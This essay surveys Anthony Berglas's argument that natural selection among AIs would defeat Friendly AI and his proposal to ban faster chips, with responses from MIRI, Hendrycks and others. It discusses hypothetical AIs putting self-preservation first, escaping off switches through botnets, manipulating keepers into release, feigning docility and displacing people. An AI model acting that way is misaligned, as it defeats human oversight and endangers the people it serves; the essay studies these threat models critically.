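# Anthony Berglas on Friendly AI and limiting computer hardware

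## Berglas's writings and the Friendly AI idea he rejects

Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist in Australia, has argued since 2008 that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would probably destroy humanity. Part of his argument is against a research programme called Friendly AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the name for an AI whose design leads it to benefit people and to keep that aim as it improves itself. Yudkowsky also founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which came to pursue the idea. Berglas doubts that anyone can build an AI that stays friendly and instead proposes a legal limit on computer hardware.

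Berglas is a programmer whose doubts about the benefits of computers in general make giving up fast ones seem a small loss. In *Why it is Important that Software Projects Fail* (2008), written the year he began his AI paper, he argued that automation had not made bureaucracies more efficient since the 1950s, because added complexity had cancelled out each worker's gains in productivity. His usual example is the Australian Tax Office. By his count, it cost about 1.5% of GDP both in 1955, when clerks processed returns with fountain pens, and in 2008, when people handled few returns.

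### Three texts, 2008 to 2015

Berglas (2008) summarised his whole case in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, which surveys AI techniques, explains human motives as products of evolution, and describes the danger and the remedy. He revised the paper until its ninth draft in January 2012 and later marked it as superseded by the website for his book. He says he developed the main ideas largely independently of Yudkowsky and of Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularised the word "Singularity" for a runaway rise in machine intelligence. The paper's bibliography lists two pieces by Yudkowsky from 2006 but not his near-book-length treatment of Friendly AI from 2001, and Berglas rejects the idea in a few sentences.

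Berglas responded to Friendly AI at greater length on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with Yudkowsky's readers. His post *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* most likely dates from autumn 2014, because a reader commented on its score as of 15 October and Berglas was still seeking reviewers for a late draft of a book that came out the following February. The post argues against the theory of AI goals behind Friendly AI, which the paper had barely discussed, and reprints long extracts from the book.

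The post also reverses Berglas's position in the paper, where he had accepted the usual view that an AI would try to survive because it could achieve nothing else if it were dead. He now says that existence is the "one and only super goal" and that every other goal serves it.

By mid-October the post had 6 votes in favour and 19 against. In his replies, collected under *All of aberglas's Comments + Replies*, Berglas complained that one had to go back more than a hundred posts to find another that readers had voted down so strongly. He wrote that he had not meant the post to be "anti-anything".

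The book followed within months. Barnes & Noble lists Berglas as the publisher of *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* and dates the e-book to 28 February 2015. A 484-page paperback came out on 8 March. According to the publisher's description, the largest part of the book is a moderately technical tour of existing AI, from logic and vision to robotics. The description also says that intelligent machines will arrive as a succession of increasingly capable software tools, which people will release and use in the ordinary way, and that the book examines how those tools will affect society in the medium term. The extracts in the post also describe life as an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Such a program could run on many computers at once, would never die of old age, and could replace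 parts of its own mind with better ones.

### A machine that can program itself

Berglas and the people he disagrees with start from the same premise. Berglas reasons that human intelligence comes from physical processes in the brain, so an intelligent machine is possible even if nobody can say how hard it is to build. If people build one that programs about as well as they do, it can understand its own program and improve a copy. The copy is slightly smarter, so it can make slightly better improvements to the next version, and so on. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Berglas contrasts it with other technologies, such as aeroplanes, which do not design new aeroplanes.

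He calls the process exponential and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. Taken literally, that means the machine improves at a rate proportional to the intelligence it already has. If I is intelligence and t is time,

dI/dt = kI, so that I(t) = I₀eᵏᵗ.

The outcome depends on k. If k stays constant, a barely intelligent machine quickly becomes a superintelligence. If each gain is harder to find than the last, k shrinks as I grows, and the rise may slow down or stop. Berglas's own illustration works against his argument here. He rewrote a television interview with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so that HAL describes reviewing its own code. HAL found 10,345 errors on the first pass, 234 on the second and none since. It adds that improvements continue, but the error counts are those of a process with less and less left to find.

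For the claim that the difficulty does not mount up, he relies on genetics. The human genome holds about as much data as an audio CD, some 700 megabytes. Berglas takes 1.5% of it to encode genes, a tenth of that to bear on intelligence, and 1% of what remains to differ between chimpanzees and people:

700 MB × 0.015 × 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 MB.

Berglas infers that if so little separates an ape from a human, a few insights might produce a thinking machine quite suddenly, and a superhuman machine might not be much harder to build than a human-level one. The support for this is weak. The 10% is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the DNA between genes, some of which he grants is important. A short program can also take a very long time to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this one.

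Years earlier, Yudkowsky (2001) had taken a similar view of the speed in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He thought AIs might pass the human level very quickly and go far beyond it, because they could rewrite themselves, add hardware, and run on transistors, which are much faster than neurons. He treated this as a design problem, whereas Berglas took it as a reason to keep such machines from running.

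### Designing the goals first

Under Yudkowsky's definition of Friendly AI, an AI that makes plans in the real world should act in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. This applies both to AIs that have just become able to plan and to far more advanced ones, which make the problem hard. A solution must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since either would fail in the long run, and designers should not assume that they can restrain it by force. These conditions exclude most of the safeguards people think of first, so the AI's makers have to get its goals right while they still can. The book's longest chapter, nearly 150 pages, is about how to build those goals.

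Yudkowsky did not think of friendliness as a list of rules. In one of his examples, two factions on an imaginary planet fight over whether cars should drive on the left or the right. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and use that one. Sceptics raised the case of an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory, and turns the whole solar system into computing equipment to do so, killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that the story only works because everyone hearing it can tell that this is unfriendly. He argued that people use some complicated inner machinery to make that judgement, and that an AI that fully understood the machinery could make it too. He offered no finished account of what friendliness consists of. His summary for other people included "the elimination of involuntary pain,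 death, coercion, and stupidity", and he added that it was not meant for an AI to read.

Several headings in the table of contents show how much his views differed from Berglas's. In one, he states that selfishness is an evolved trait, which suggests that a mind that did not evolve need not be selfish. In the policy chapter, he marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with minus signs and selective support with a plus sign.

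### Why an AI would keep the goals it has

The Friendly AI idea depends on two claims about goals. The first is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Greater intelligence would make it better at producing them but would not lead it to decide that the goal is silly, because it could only judge that by some other goal, and it has none.

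*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a later LessWrong essay, separates two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The ordinary version says that arbitrarily intelligent agents *can* pursue almost any goal, and the strong version says that building a superintelligence with a bizarre goal poses no special difficulty. Defenders of the thesis are usually arguing against a particular view. *General purpose intelligence*, which credits Bostrom with formalising the idea, is directed at people who expect a sufficiently smart AI to work out the right morality by itself. If the thesis is true, nobody can count on that, but a superintelligence with a benevolent goal is also possible, and Friendly AI depends on this possibility.

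Berglas describes the thesis as following from moral scepticism, the view that there is no moral knowledge. The thesis does not need that premise, because a machine could know every moral truth and still not be motivated to act on it.

The second claim concerns instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with almost any other aim. Berglas takes his list from Bostrom and from Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had described such drives earlier. The paperclip AI would try to stay in existence because it could not make paperclips otherwise. It would also try to become more intelligent and inventive, and to acquire resources, including those people were using. It might eventually convert the universe into paperclip machinery, without any ill will towards the people it destroyed.

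Friendly AI relies on the last item on the list, "goal-content integrity", or goal preservation. If the paperclip AI could rewrite itself to care about staples instead, it would judge the change by its current goals. It would refuse, because its future self would make staples and the world would contain fewer paperclips. An AI that wanted people to flourish would likewise refuse to become indifferent to them. Its makers would not have to protect its goals, because the AI would do so itself, and more competently as it became more capable.

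Berglas's HAL does something close to this. When asked how it chooses its next emotional state, HAL says it judges each candidate by an analysis it made in the previous state. But HAL recently rewrote its emotions because certain conflicts made it uneasy, and it calls goals "rather nebulous and arbitrary". A mind that judges changes to itself by its current values can still change a great deal if those values are vague.

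Berglas was also sceptical of the reasoning behind the list. His bibliography note on Omohundro's paper says that Omohundro tried to derive an AI's goals from economics rather than evolution, and objects that "evolution drives economic behaviour".

### The head start

One well-behaved AI would not protect people from another built by someone less careful. Berglas attributes to Yudkowsky the strategy of making the very first AI friendly. That AI could begin reprogramming itself before any other existed, so no rival could catch up, at least initially, and it might be able to prevent unfriendly AIs from arising.

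The strategy depends on fast self-improvement, which is also what makes an unfriendly AI frightening. If two projects were a month apart on the same exponential curve and intelligence doubled every day, the leader would be about a billion times more capable than the follower. If intelligence doubled every two years, the leader would be only about 3% more capable, which is too small a lead for a friendly AI to protect against an unfriendly one.

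The friendly project also has to finish before any unfriendly one. One commenter on Berglas's post accepted the argument about a head start and thought it the main reason for pessimism, because a Friendly AI takes longer to build and a lead of a few days would be enough for an unfriendly one to win.

### MIRI's work when Berglas wrote

By the time of the post, MIRI had been working on the problem for over a decade, though not always directly. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of an October 2013 meeting. In it, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, explained MIRI's strategy to three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on where to give, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser said that MIRI had been busy with strategy research, community-building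 and rationality training for most of its history. He said other groups had taken these over, and he had turned to technical work at the start of 2013.

Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". In practice this meant doing mathematics. MIRI held research workshops, and Yudkowsky's next task was to write up a set of open problems in Friendly AI. Another researcher was developing a theory of probabilistic metamathematics from a November 2012 workshop. Nobody in the discussion spoke as though a design for a Friendly AI existed.

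In the transcript, Yudkowsky also qualified the argument that an AI will guard its own goals, saying he did not expect this to happen by default. In a system that rewrites itself, he said, an error in the parts that control self-modification could "twist the future purpose of the system", and every such rewrite was a potentially critical failure. Testing would not be enough to show that the system was safe, because a superintelligence would operate in conditions that no test had covered. He doubted that statistical tests could give even 90% confidence. Safety therefore had to be designed into the architecture from the start, and he was much more pessimistic about adding it to an existing system.

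Steinhardt was not convinced. He thought that the more technical safety research was done, the later developers could bring in safety. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because nobody understood the inner workings of, say, its vision module. Yudkowsky largely conceded that point, so long as the module only supplied information and did not set policy.

In 2013, MIRI held that a superintelligence would try to keep its goals, but that enabling it to do so through thousands of rewrites was an unsolved technical problem. (MIRI has since called for a halt to the development of superintelligence.) Berglas's objection would stand even if MIRI had solved that problem. He concludes that Friendly AI is "probably just wishful thinking", because natural selection among AIs would in time favour those that put their own existence first, whatever goals their makers had given them. He also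 concludes that the law should forbid making faster computer chips, to limit the processing power available to any AI and delay humanity's end by a few decades or centuries.

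## Why Berglas expects natural selection to defeat Friendly AI

Berglas accepts that somebody might build an AI that is friendly at first, but he argues in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* that it would not stay friendly. He compares giving an AI its first goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person can keep the pencil up for a considerable time, but eventually a puff of wind or a slight vibration will tip it over, and it will never stand up again by itself.

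In his main illustration, several superintelligences all make paperclips. Through a random event or a programming error, one of them loses that goal and simply keeps itself going. It no longer bears the cost of making paperclips, so over time it becomes better at existing than the others and displaces them. If the goal is human welfare instead of paperclips, this becomes an argument against Friendly AI:

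1. There will be many AIs, or many competing components within one.
2. Their goals will vary, if only through error.
3. There will never be enough hardware to run every possible program.
4. Serving people uses resources that an AI could spend on itself.
5. So AIs that seek only to exist will gain hardware at the expense of the rest and finally displace them.

Berglas thinks AI applications already compete to survive, because they need money for development and those that don't attract it fade away. For now, people decide which ones survive. He compares the software to domestic animals, since people want a horse to be fast and a pig to be fat. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had to play well or its makers would have turned it off. He expects this to change once an AI can program itself and people no longer control it. In the 2012 paper, Berglas asked why such an AI would "waste even 1% of the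 world's resources on man".

In 2012, Berglas still treated survival as a means to other goals, so an AI could have fought to survive for the sake of people and remained friendly. He added that people would give AIs competitive aims because they would want to beat rival companies and countries. He later came to see existence as the "super goal". On that view, making people happy is only a means for an AI to survive, and it works only while people control the software.

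### Why an AI would not love anyone

Berglas argues that people love their children, partners and parents most strongly because such love helped their ancestors to have grandchildren. Software does not die of old age, so it needs no children to replace it. It spreads when its components run on another computer, and therefore needs no mate and has no parents.

Berglas explains cooperation in a similar way. People work in groups because one person can do only so much, whereas an AI that gains access to another computer can run its own mind there and has no tribe to please. Most people would not think of killing an old woman for the pension she is carrying home, even if they were sure of getting away with it. Berglas attributes this to the success of societies whose members have strong moral feelings. An AI that had helped to program itself would understand its own mind and do whatever it judged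 best for its survival. He expects separate AIs to value a reputation for honesty when dealing with other powerful AIs, but people would have little to offer in such deals.

These are reasons why selection would not produce kindness in an AI. Yudkowsky did not expect it to, since the designers of a Friendly AI build in the concern for people. Berglas's account of love therefore counts against Friendly AI only if selection can remove that concern.

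### How fast a self-serving AI would gain

Berglas gives no figures for the cost of friendliness, but an invented example shows what depends on it. Suppose a purely self-serving AI doubles its resources every year, while a friendly one gives up 10% of its growth rate to look after people. The self-serving AI starts with a thousandth of the friendly one's resources. After t years, the ratio between them is

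(1/1,000) × 2^t / 2^(0.9t) = 2^(0.1t) / 1,000.

The self-serving AI catches up with the AI that helps people when 2^(0.1t) = 1,000, which takes about 100 years. After another century, it is a thousand times larger than the other AI. If helping people reduces the growth rate by only 1%, catching up takes about 1,000 years. If the AIs double every day, the 100 years become 100 days.

No AI could sustain this growth on Earth. By the time the two are equal, the friendly AI has grown by a factor of about 10^27. If it started with one kilogram of computers and grew only by adding more, it would need over a hundred times the mass of the Earth. Growth would slow long before that, and the outcome would then depend on whether one AI could take hardware from another.

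The friendly AI could also delay spending on people. If it spends nothing on them until growth ends, both AIs double yearly and the rival remains at a thousandth of its size. People would need food and medicine sooner, but much else could wait. A commenter on Berglas's post similarly argued that an AI that prefers a paperclip today to one tomorrow will lose to a more patient rival. A power-hungry AI can be impatient too, if it values a 25% chance of ultimate power today as highly as a 50% chance tomorrow.

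The friendly AI could also destroy its rival early. After 50 years it is still about 31 times larger than the rival, so it has decades to act. But it would have to keep watching for new rivals, which would also take resources. The example supports Berglas only if friendliness is a lasting disadvantage and the friendly AI cannot suppress its rivals.

### Whether an AI would let its goals change

Several readers of Berglas's post thought he had skipped the period that matters most. One wrote that a new AI has been through no natural selection, so it may have almost any goals. Another answered that selection depends more on iterations than on years. An AI that sent out slightly different copies of itself, or tested variants in simulation and released the promising ones, could evolve much faster than living things do. Berglas expects AIs to improve themselves within hours, but repeated improvement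 changes an AI's goals only if the goals vary along with the abilities.

A capable AI would try to prevent that. One commenter said that a paperclip AI would spend resources guarding against value drift (gradual change in its goals) and would destroy AIs with competing goals while they were young, because this would lead to more paperclips. Another suggested that the AI could keep its source code on several synchronised drives.

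Others thought drift might be an advantage. An AI whose copies had slightly different values could adapt to new rivals, while one that prevented all drift would have to spend resources doing so. The reply was that a paperclip AI can change its methods without changing its goal. If behaving like a drifting AI produced more paperclips, it would behave like one. This answers the point about adapting, but it does not show that an AI *can* keep its goals. Another reader pointed out that a self-improving AI has to predict what a successor more complex and intelligent than itself will want.

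Berglas agreed that this was the key issue. He wrote that the orthogonality thesis was "obviously sound for an instant", but that goal stability was not clear. He argued that if there were several AIs and any instability, the ones with the best goals for existing would be the ones that existed. He called this a tautology, which it is, so it can't be used to predict what the survivors would be like. He admitted that their goals were unclear and might include friendliness towards other AIs.

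The "super goal" held up less well against criticism. A critic objected that Berglas had turned an evolutionary tendency into something that every agent wants at every moment. His premises implied only that AIs would converge on survival values if selection had plenty of time and nothing else interfered, and even then survival need not be their only aim. Berglas says an apple tree's goal is for its genes to exist, so he uses the word "goal" even for things that make no choices. When a reader offered suicide, celibacy and sacrifice for strangers as human counterexamples, Berglas called them good ones but replied that they were rare. The selection argument doesn't need the super goal, because an AI could outlast others without wanting to survive.

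The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives another reason why a fixed goal might put an AI at a disadvantage. As the AI's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep translating "paperclip" into its new concepts, and it must also reject changes that would make its motives more adaptive. In a close race, that burden could make it lose. The essay's author expects the winners to pursue greater intelligence, whereas Berglas expects them to pursue existence, and neither outcome ensures anything good for people. One commenter doubted that intelligence would win at all and, citing ants, suggested that huge numbers of simple agents that copied themselves using few resources and stole useful mechanisms from one another might beat a few clever ones. The author replied that ants are not competing to rule, and that people could change the ants' environment faster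 than the ants could adapt.

Selection of this kind shows which minds would win a contest, not which minds can exist, so it does not refute the ordinary version of the orthogonality thesis. The essay accepts that version and lists findings that would count against the rest of its argument. One would be that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changes. Another, which the essay calls the real crux, would be a single dominant AI that locked in a narrow goal before selection could act.

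### One AI or many

Berglas concedes that natural selection "would no longer apply" to a single AI without competition. He thinks this state would be unstable because the AI would run on many computers, with many partly independent processes. If any part began to improve itself, it would come to dominate the rest.

His example is a component that proves theorems. When a better one appears, the AI adopts it and the old one in effect dies, whether people or the AI made the replacement. But the AI adopts the new component because it is better at proving theorems. An AI that wanted people to flourish could choose its parts by how well they served that aim, and competition among them would then make it better at being friendly. For Berglas's conclusion to follow, a component must be able to spread without the AI's approval, as a cancer does in a body. Posting as aberglas, he compared replacing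 components to gene swapping, only done consciously. But conscious choice would let an AI keep out parts that threatened its goals.

The earlier paper also weakens the claim that a ruling AI would be unstable. In it, Berglas imagined an AI that controlled the world and then broke into fragments, and he expected the stronger fragments to react quickly to the threat from weaker ones. A ruling AI that reacted as quickly to its own rebellious parts could last a long time.

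Berglas's belief in rapid self-improvement creates another difficulty for his argument. If an AI can go from barely intelligent to superintelligent very quickly, the first one may have no rivals, leaving selection nothing to act on. Progress slow enough for many AIs to develop side by side would also give people longer to choose among them. His argument requires both many AIs and a loss of human control. That combination is possible, but fast self-improvement alone does not lead to it.

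### Wild or domesticated

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, argues at greater length than Berglas that natural selection will act on many AIs. He expects useful AIs to multiply gradually, because companies, armies and individuals will want different ones. He then applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Later AIs can resemble earlier ones without being exact copies, because even developers who train a model from scratch reuse designs and data that worked before.

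Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behavior spreads it at the expense of others, whatever its intentions, so his argument does not depend on the AI having a super goal. He imagines one AI that is easy to deactivate and another that people have built into their daily operations. People are more likely to switch off the first, which leaves the second to spread.

He also cites the Price equation, a general description of how the average of a trait changes in a population, which makes no reference to genes. In its usual form it is

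w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z could be the share of its resources that an AI spends on people, and w the number of copies or successors it leaves. A bar and E both denote averages over all the AIs. The covariance term measures selection. If AIs that spend more on people leave fewer successors, this term is negative and lowers the average share. The last term covers changes between an AI and its successors, such as a repair that restores a lost concern for people. Berglas assumes that the covariance is negative and that repairs are too small to offset it.

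Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind human kindness would make AIs kind to people. People repay favours, but a far more capable AI would gain little from people and might treat them as people treat ravens. Evolution can also favour helping relatives, when the benefit to the relative multiplied by the degree of relatedness exceeds the helper's loss, but humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Hendrycks expects AIs to cooperate with one another, while Berglas thinks they would seldom need to, but neither expects them to cooperate with people. Hendrycks is more hopeful about deliberate countermeasures. He recommends combining better training objectives, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions that restrain AIs, since each has flaws. He adds that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection.

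The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. In terms of the Price equation, breeders can make the covariance between gentleness and reproduction positive. Boudry and Friederich define domestication as human control over reproduction. By that definition, the AIs of their time were domesticated, because people decided which models to develop and release. Berglas had made the same comparison with his horse and pig, so he disagrees with them mainly about how long people will control which AIs reproduce.

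Competition between companies might weaken that control, but Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer under commercial pressure because customers and regulators demanded it. They grant that AI is harder to regulate because it is more opaque and has far more uses. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army could breed AIs to kill. An AI that was already selfish might pretend to be docile, but they say this presupposes the selfishness that selection was meant to explain. They leave aside the argument, which Berglas used in 2012, that an AI would protect itself as a means to other goals.

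They also doubt that AIs beyond human control would evolve blindly. A superintelligence could plan its own development, so they ask why it would submit to a bumbling process of trial and error. This is a good reply if one AI is in charge. If several compete, each can plan its own changes, but none controls the whole population, and those that devote the least to anything besides competing may still spread.

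Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection could make them dominant and hard to switch off. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for general readers, Boudry (2025) wrote that working on the paper had brought their views closer together. Friederich now worried less about evolution producing selfish AIs, though he still feared other disasters, while Boudry took the evolutionary danger more seriously. Berglas's prediction therefore depends largely on who controls the copying of AIs, which people can monitor and try to regulate.

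### Off switches, locked rooms and chains of AIs

Berglas deals more briefly with three ways of controlling an AI without relying on its goodwill. The first is to turn it off. He replies that nobody can switch off a computer that belongs to another company or government, and that some of the atomic bomb's developers tried to stop it and failed. An AI might also spread across a botnet, a network of other people's computers under hidden control, and even ordinary botnets are very hard to eliminate. These objections don't depend on natural selection and would apply equally to an AI with a fixed, harmful goal.

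Developers could also keep the AI in a locked room with no internet connection. Berglas expects it to become very good at manipulating people and to persuade someone to release it. He also argues that even if the first team contained its AI, less disciplined teams would soon build others that escaped. This second reason is stronger because it applies even if a locked room can contain an AI.

In 2007 the researcher Stuart Armstrong made the third proposal, a chain of AIs in which each supervises a slightly smarter one. People can control the first because it is not much more intelligent than they are. Berglas doubts that any machine could keep control of one smarter than itself, let alone that control could last along a whole chain, and says the idea goes against the forces of evolution. But evolution has little bearing on the proposal unless the AIs in the chain compete, and Armstrong kept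 each gap small so that every AI could understand the next. The length of the chain is a more serious problem. If each link had a 99% chance of working, independently of the others, all the links in a chain of 100 would work only about 37% of the time.

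## Why Berglas would restrict chips and not research

Berglas sees no reliable way to control a superintelligence once it exists, so he looks for a way to withhold something needed to create one. An AI needs a program and a computer to run it on. He thinks governments have no hope of suppressing the program but might be able to restrict the computers.

### Why he thinks nobody can stop the research

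In his 2012 paper, Berglas compares preventing people from building intelligent computers to stopping the spread of knowledge. Once Eve has picked the apple, it is very hard to put it back on the tree. As researchers get close to building such a computer, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish the work. A ban on research would have to reach every such team, and it would matter most when little work remained.

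The small team is plausible because of his genome estimate. By his count, only about 0.01 MB of genetic data separates human from chimpanzee intelligence, so a few insights might be enough. He adds that DNA has no room for "some large and arbitrary program", even if the parts that look like junk turn out to matter. They could change the figure a great deal, however. He puts the difference between the two species outside the genes at 5%. If a tenth of that also bears on intelligence, it adds

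700 MB × 0.985 × 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 3.4 MB,

which is over 300 times his estimate. At one byte per letter, 0.01 MB is about five pages of print, while 3.4 MB would fill seven ordinary books. That is still small for a computer program, but it is a lot for a few insights.

Berglas also expects a thinking machine to combine techniques that researchers already have, such as formal logic, neural networks, decision trees and Bayesian networks. He calls the result an *Eierlegende Wollmilchsau*, German for an imaginary pig that lays eggs and gives wool and milk. Google and Microsoft were investing heavily in such techniques, and he thought demand for cleverer machines would grow as robots came into use outside factories. If he is right, governments have no single dangerous line of research to forbid.

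### Chips and plutonium

Making fast chips takes large investments, very precise machinery and large teams, with specialists in everything from ultra-pure silicon to logical design, so nobody can do it in a garage. Berglas therefore proposes a moratorium on faster computers. Governments would outlaw the manufacture of fast chips, which would leave any AI short of processing power.

Berglas cites the control of nuclear fuel as a precedent for restricting chips. He says it is relatively easy to make an atomic bomb with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but much harder to make the fuel, and "that is why we are alive today". In this comparison, fast chips correspond to the fuel and the AI program to the bomb's design. He admits that the controls on bomb materials are far from perfect, but thinks governments could strengthen them if they had the will.

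He then asks whether people would welcome a safe and affordable car that ran on plutonium as an answer to high fuel prices. He thinks they would refuse because the cars would spread plutonium throughout society. He considers fast computers just as useful to their owners and just as dangerous to have everywhere. But people already owned the computers, and nobody has ever sold a plutonium car.

Berglas acknowledges that existing computers may already be powerful enough to support intelligence, particularly if someone combines them into supercomputers or botnets. Ideally, he says, governments would also make new processors weaker than current ones and destroy existing ones. But his objection to the off switch is that nobody can turn off a computer that belongs to another government, and destroying one would be difficult for the same reason.

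### How many computers match a brain

Berglas uses speech to estimate how close existing computers are to matching a human brain. He says that an ordinary desktop can understand speech almost as well as a person can, and that the parts of the brain that do this take up well over 0.01% of its volume. If one desktop does the work of a ten-thousandth of a brain, 10,000 desktops do the work of a whole one.

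He calls the analysis crude. He says speech takes up "well over" 0.01% of the brain, so fewer desktops might be enough. If the figure is 0.1%, the number falls to 1,000. The number rises if the desktop is doing less than the brain does, which is likely, because a program can transcribe a sentence without understanding much of it.

His figures for neurons point to a far larger number, although he does not do this sum. He gives the brain 100 billion neurons, each with about 7,000 connections and able to fire about 200 times a second. Counting one operation for every signal at every connection gives

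10¹¹ × 7,000 × 200 = 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

By this estimate, it would take about 47 million desktops, each performing 3 billion operations per second, to match a brain. That is surely too high, since it assumes every neuron fires at full speed all the time. Still, the two methods give results that differ by a factor of nearly 5,000, so nobody could use them to set a legal limit with any confidence.

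The machine Berglas would allow has a 10-megahertz processor and 1 megabyte of memory, about the power of a desktop in 1990. He counts it as a thousand times weaker than the computers of his day. He stops there, but with his speech estimate the next step is simple:

10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million

such machines would match one brain. A botnet of a million ordinary desktops would have the power of 100 brains, while a million of the weaker machines would have a tenth of the power of one.

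By these numbers, Berglas's plan depends heavily on destroying existing computers. If processors kept doubling in power every two years, a single desktop would match a brain after about 27 years. A ban on faster chips would prevent that, but it would leave the million-desktop botnet as powerful as before. Berglas also doesn't propose a limit on how many weak processors one owner may have, so a rich company or government could try to assemble ten million of them.

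### A small program on a slow machine

The genome estimate makes research look impossible to stop, but it also makes the hardware limit look less effective. If the essential program is tiny, a weak computer may be able to hold it. Without the last factor, which isolates the difference from chimpanzees, Berglas's calculation covers all the genes that bear on intelligence:

700 MB × 0.015 × 0.10 ≈ 1 MB.

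That is the entire memory of the machine he would permit. *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*, a similar proposal on LessWrong, roughly estimates that a limit of 2 MiB (about 2 megabytes) would very likely keep an AGI from gaining independence. That limit applies to all storage, whereas Berglas mentions only memory.

Elsewhere in the paper, Berglas says that hardware rarely holds back AI research and that the real obstacle is that nobody knows how to write the software. He admires SHRDLU, an early program that could discuss a set of toy blocks in English and plan how to move them, and that ran on a computer far less powerful than a basic mobile phone. He also notes that Bayesian networks became practical because of fast approximation methods from the late 1980s, which were an advance in mathematics rather than hardware.

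The best defence of the limit is that a short program can need an enormous amount of calculation. As Berglas says, babies are not born intelligent. Their genes supply a way of learning that takes years to produce an adult mind. By the speech estimate, one of his permitted machines would need 10 million seconds, or 116 days, to do what a brain does in one second. Five years of a child's learning would take it 50 million years. In Berglas's invented interview, HAL likewise says that better hardware simply lets it think "faster and more deeply", and that it would be the same program on a different machine.

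This defence works only if an AI needs about as much calculation as a brain. If somebody found a method a thousand times more efficient, 10,000 of the weak machines would be enough, and Berglas says nobody can stop the research that might find it. An AI that was already running could look for such methods itself. He describes a second way for it to grow, by taking over more hardware, which makes it more intelligent and so better at obtaining still more. A hardware limit would do more to slow this growth than to prevent improvements in the program.

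### What people would give up

Berglas thinks people would lose little if hardware were limited. He argues that computers reached a plateau in the 1980s, as cars had in the 1950s, because word processors, spreadsheets, databases and email all existed by then. Hardware has since become much faster, but software has become much slower "to compensate". A 1990 machine could therefore run nearly everything useful, with the possible exception of games with high-definition graphics, and programmers would have to write leaner and more reliable programs. He asks whether better-looking video games are worth the annihilation of humanity. In his bibliography, he even summarises his essay on failed software projects as concluding that "we do not really need computers at all".

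This leaves out a good deal. An uncompressed colour photograph of one million pixels takes 3 megabytes, three times the memory of the permitted machine. By his own comparison, speech recognition needs roughly a full desktop computer of his day, so people would lose it too, along with the self-driving cars he describes. Berglas might not regret losing these, since they are part of the progress he wants to slow, but many people would miss them more than the games.

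Berglas points out that a hardware limit need not prevent research into Friendly AI and "just gives us more time" for it. MIRI's work, for example, was largely mathematics and needed little computing power. The limit would also help with the worry that a careful project takes longer than a careless one, because neither could run its AI until it had enough hardware. The extra time is a minor benefit for Berglas, because he expects natural selection to defeat a Friendly AI in the end.

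His only other suggestion for slowing AI down is a joke. He writes that patent trolls, who make money by suing over trivial patents, would turn out to be "on a mission to save humanity" if they brought so many lawsuits that developing AI became uneconomical.

### Whether it would matter if machines replaced people

Some people would see no reason to delay AI, and Berglas states their case sympathetically. Worms evolved into apes and apes into people, so the step from people to AI could be just as natural, and something to celebrate. He thinks people will probably destroy the Earth within a few centuries anyway, whereas an AI might survive for millennia. He also grants that love is an illusion and that all human endeavours are ultimately futile.

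Berglas cares what happens because he expects AI to kill his two little daughters, and he would do anything for them. He accepts that evolution may have produced his love for them, but it still feels real to him. He suspects that the reader cares too.

This would not persuade someone who cares more about the survival of intelligence than about the survival of people. Berglas does not claim to have an argument that would, and his view that evolution produced all human values hardly allows one. He shows that explaining where an attachment came from gives nobody a reason to drop it. His answer also makes a temporary delay worthwhile, because if humanity has only a few centuries left, as he believes, a ban that lasted that long would protect most of the people who will live after him.

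### How realistic he thought the ban was

Berglas calls the ban a "crude solution" that might delay annihilation by a few decades or centuries. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that range, and it doesn't follow from his estimates of computing power. He also doesn't say who would enforce the ban or how inspectors would find hidden computers. He says only that action "might well be possible" if people came to consider computers as dangerous as nuclear bombs.

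Berglas considers AI a greater danger than nuclear war, global warming, biotechnology or nanotechnology. He argues that those would probably leave some people alive, and that most would allow at least some time to react. An AI could become superintelligent very quickly, and people would then face an opponent much cleverer than themselves. He therefore thinks a measure as drastic as restricting chips is justified, even though he admits that machine intelligence may prove too hard to achieve. He writes that it would be "extremely reckless" to assume that people can never build it just because they cannot build it now.

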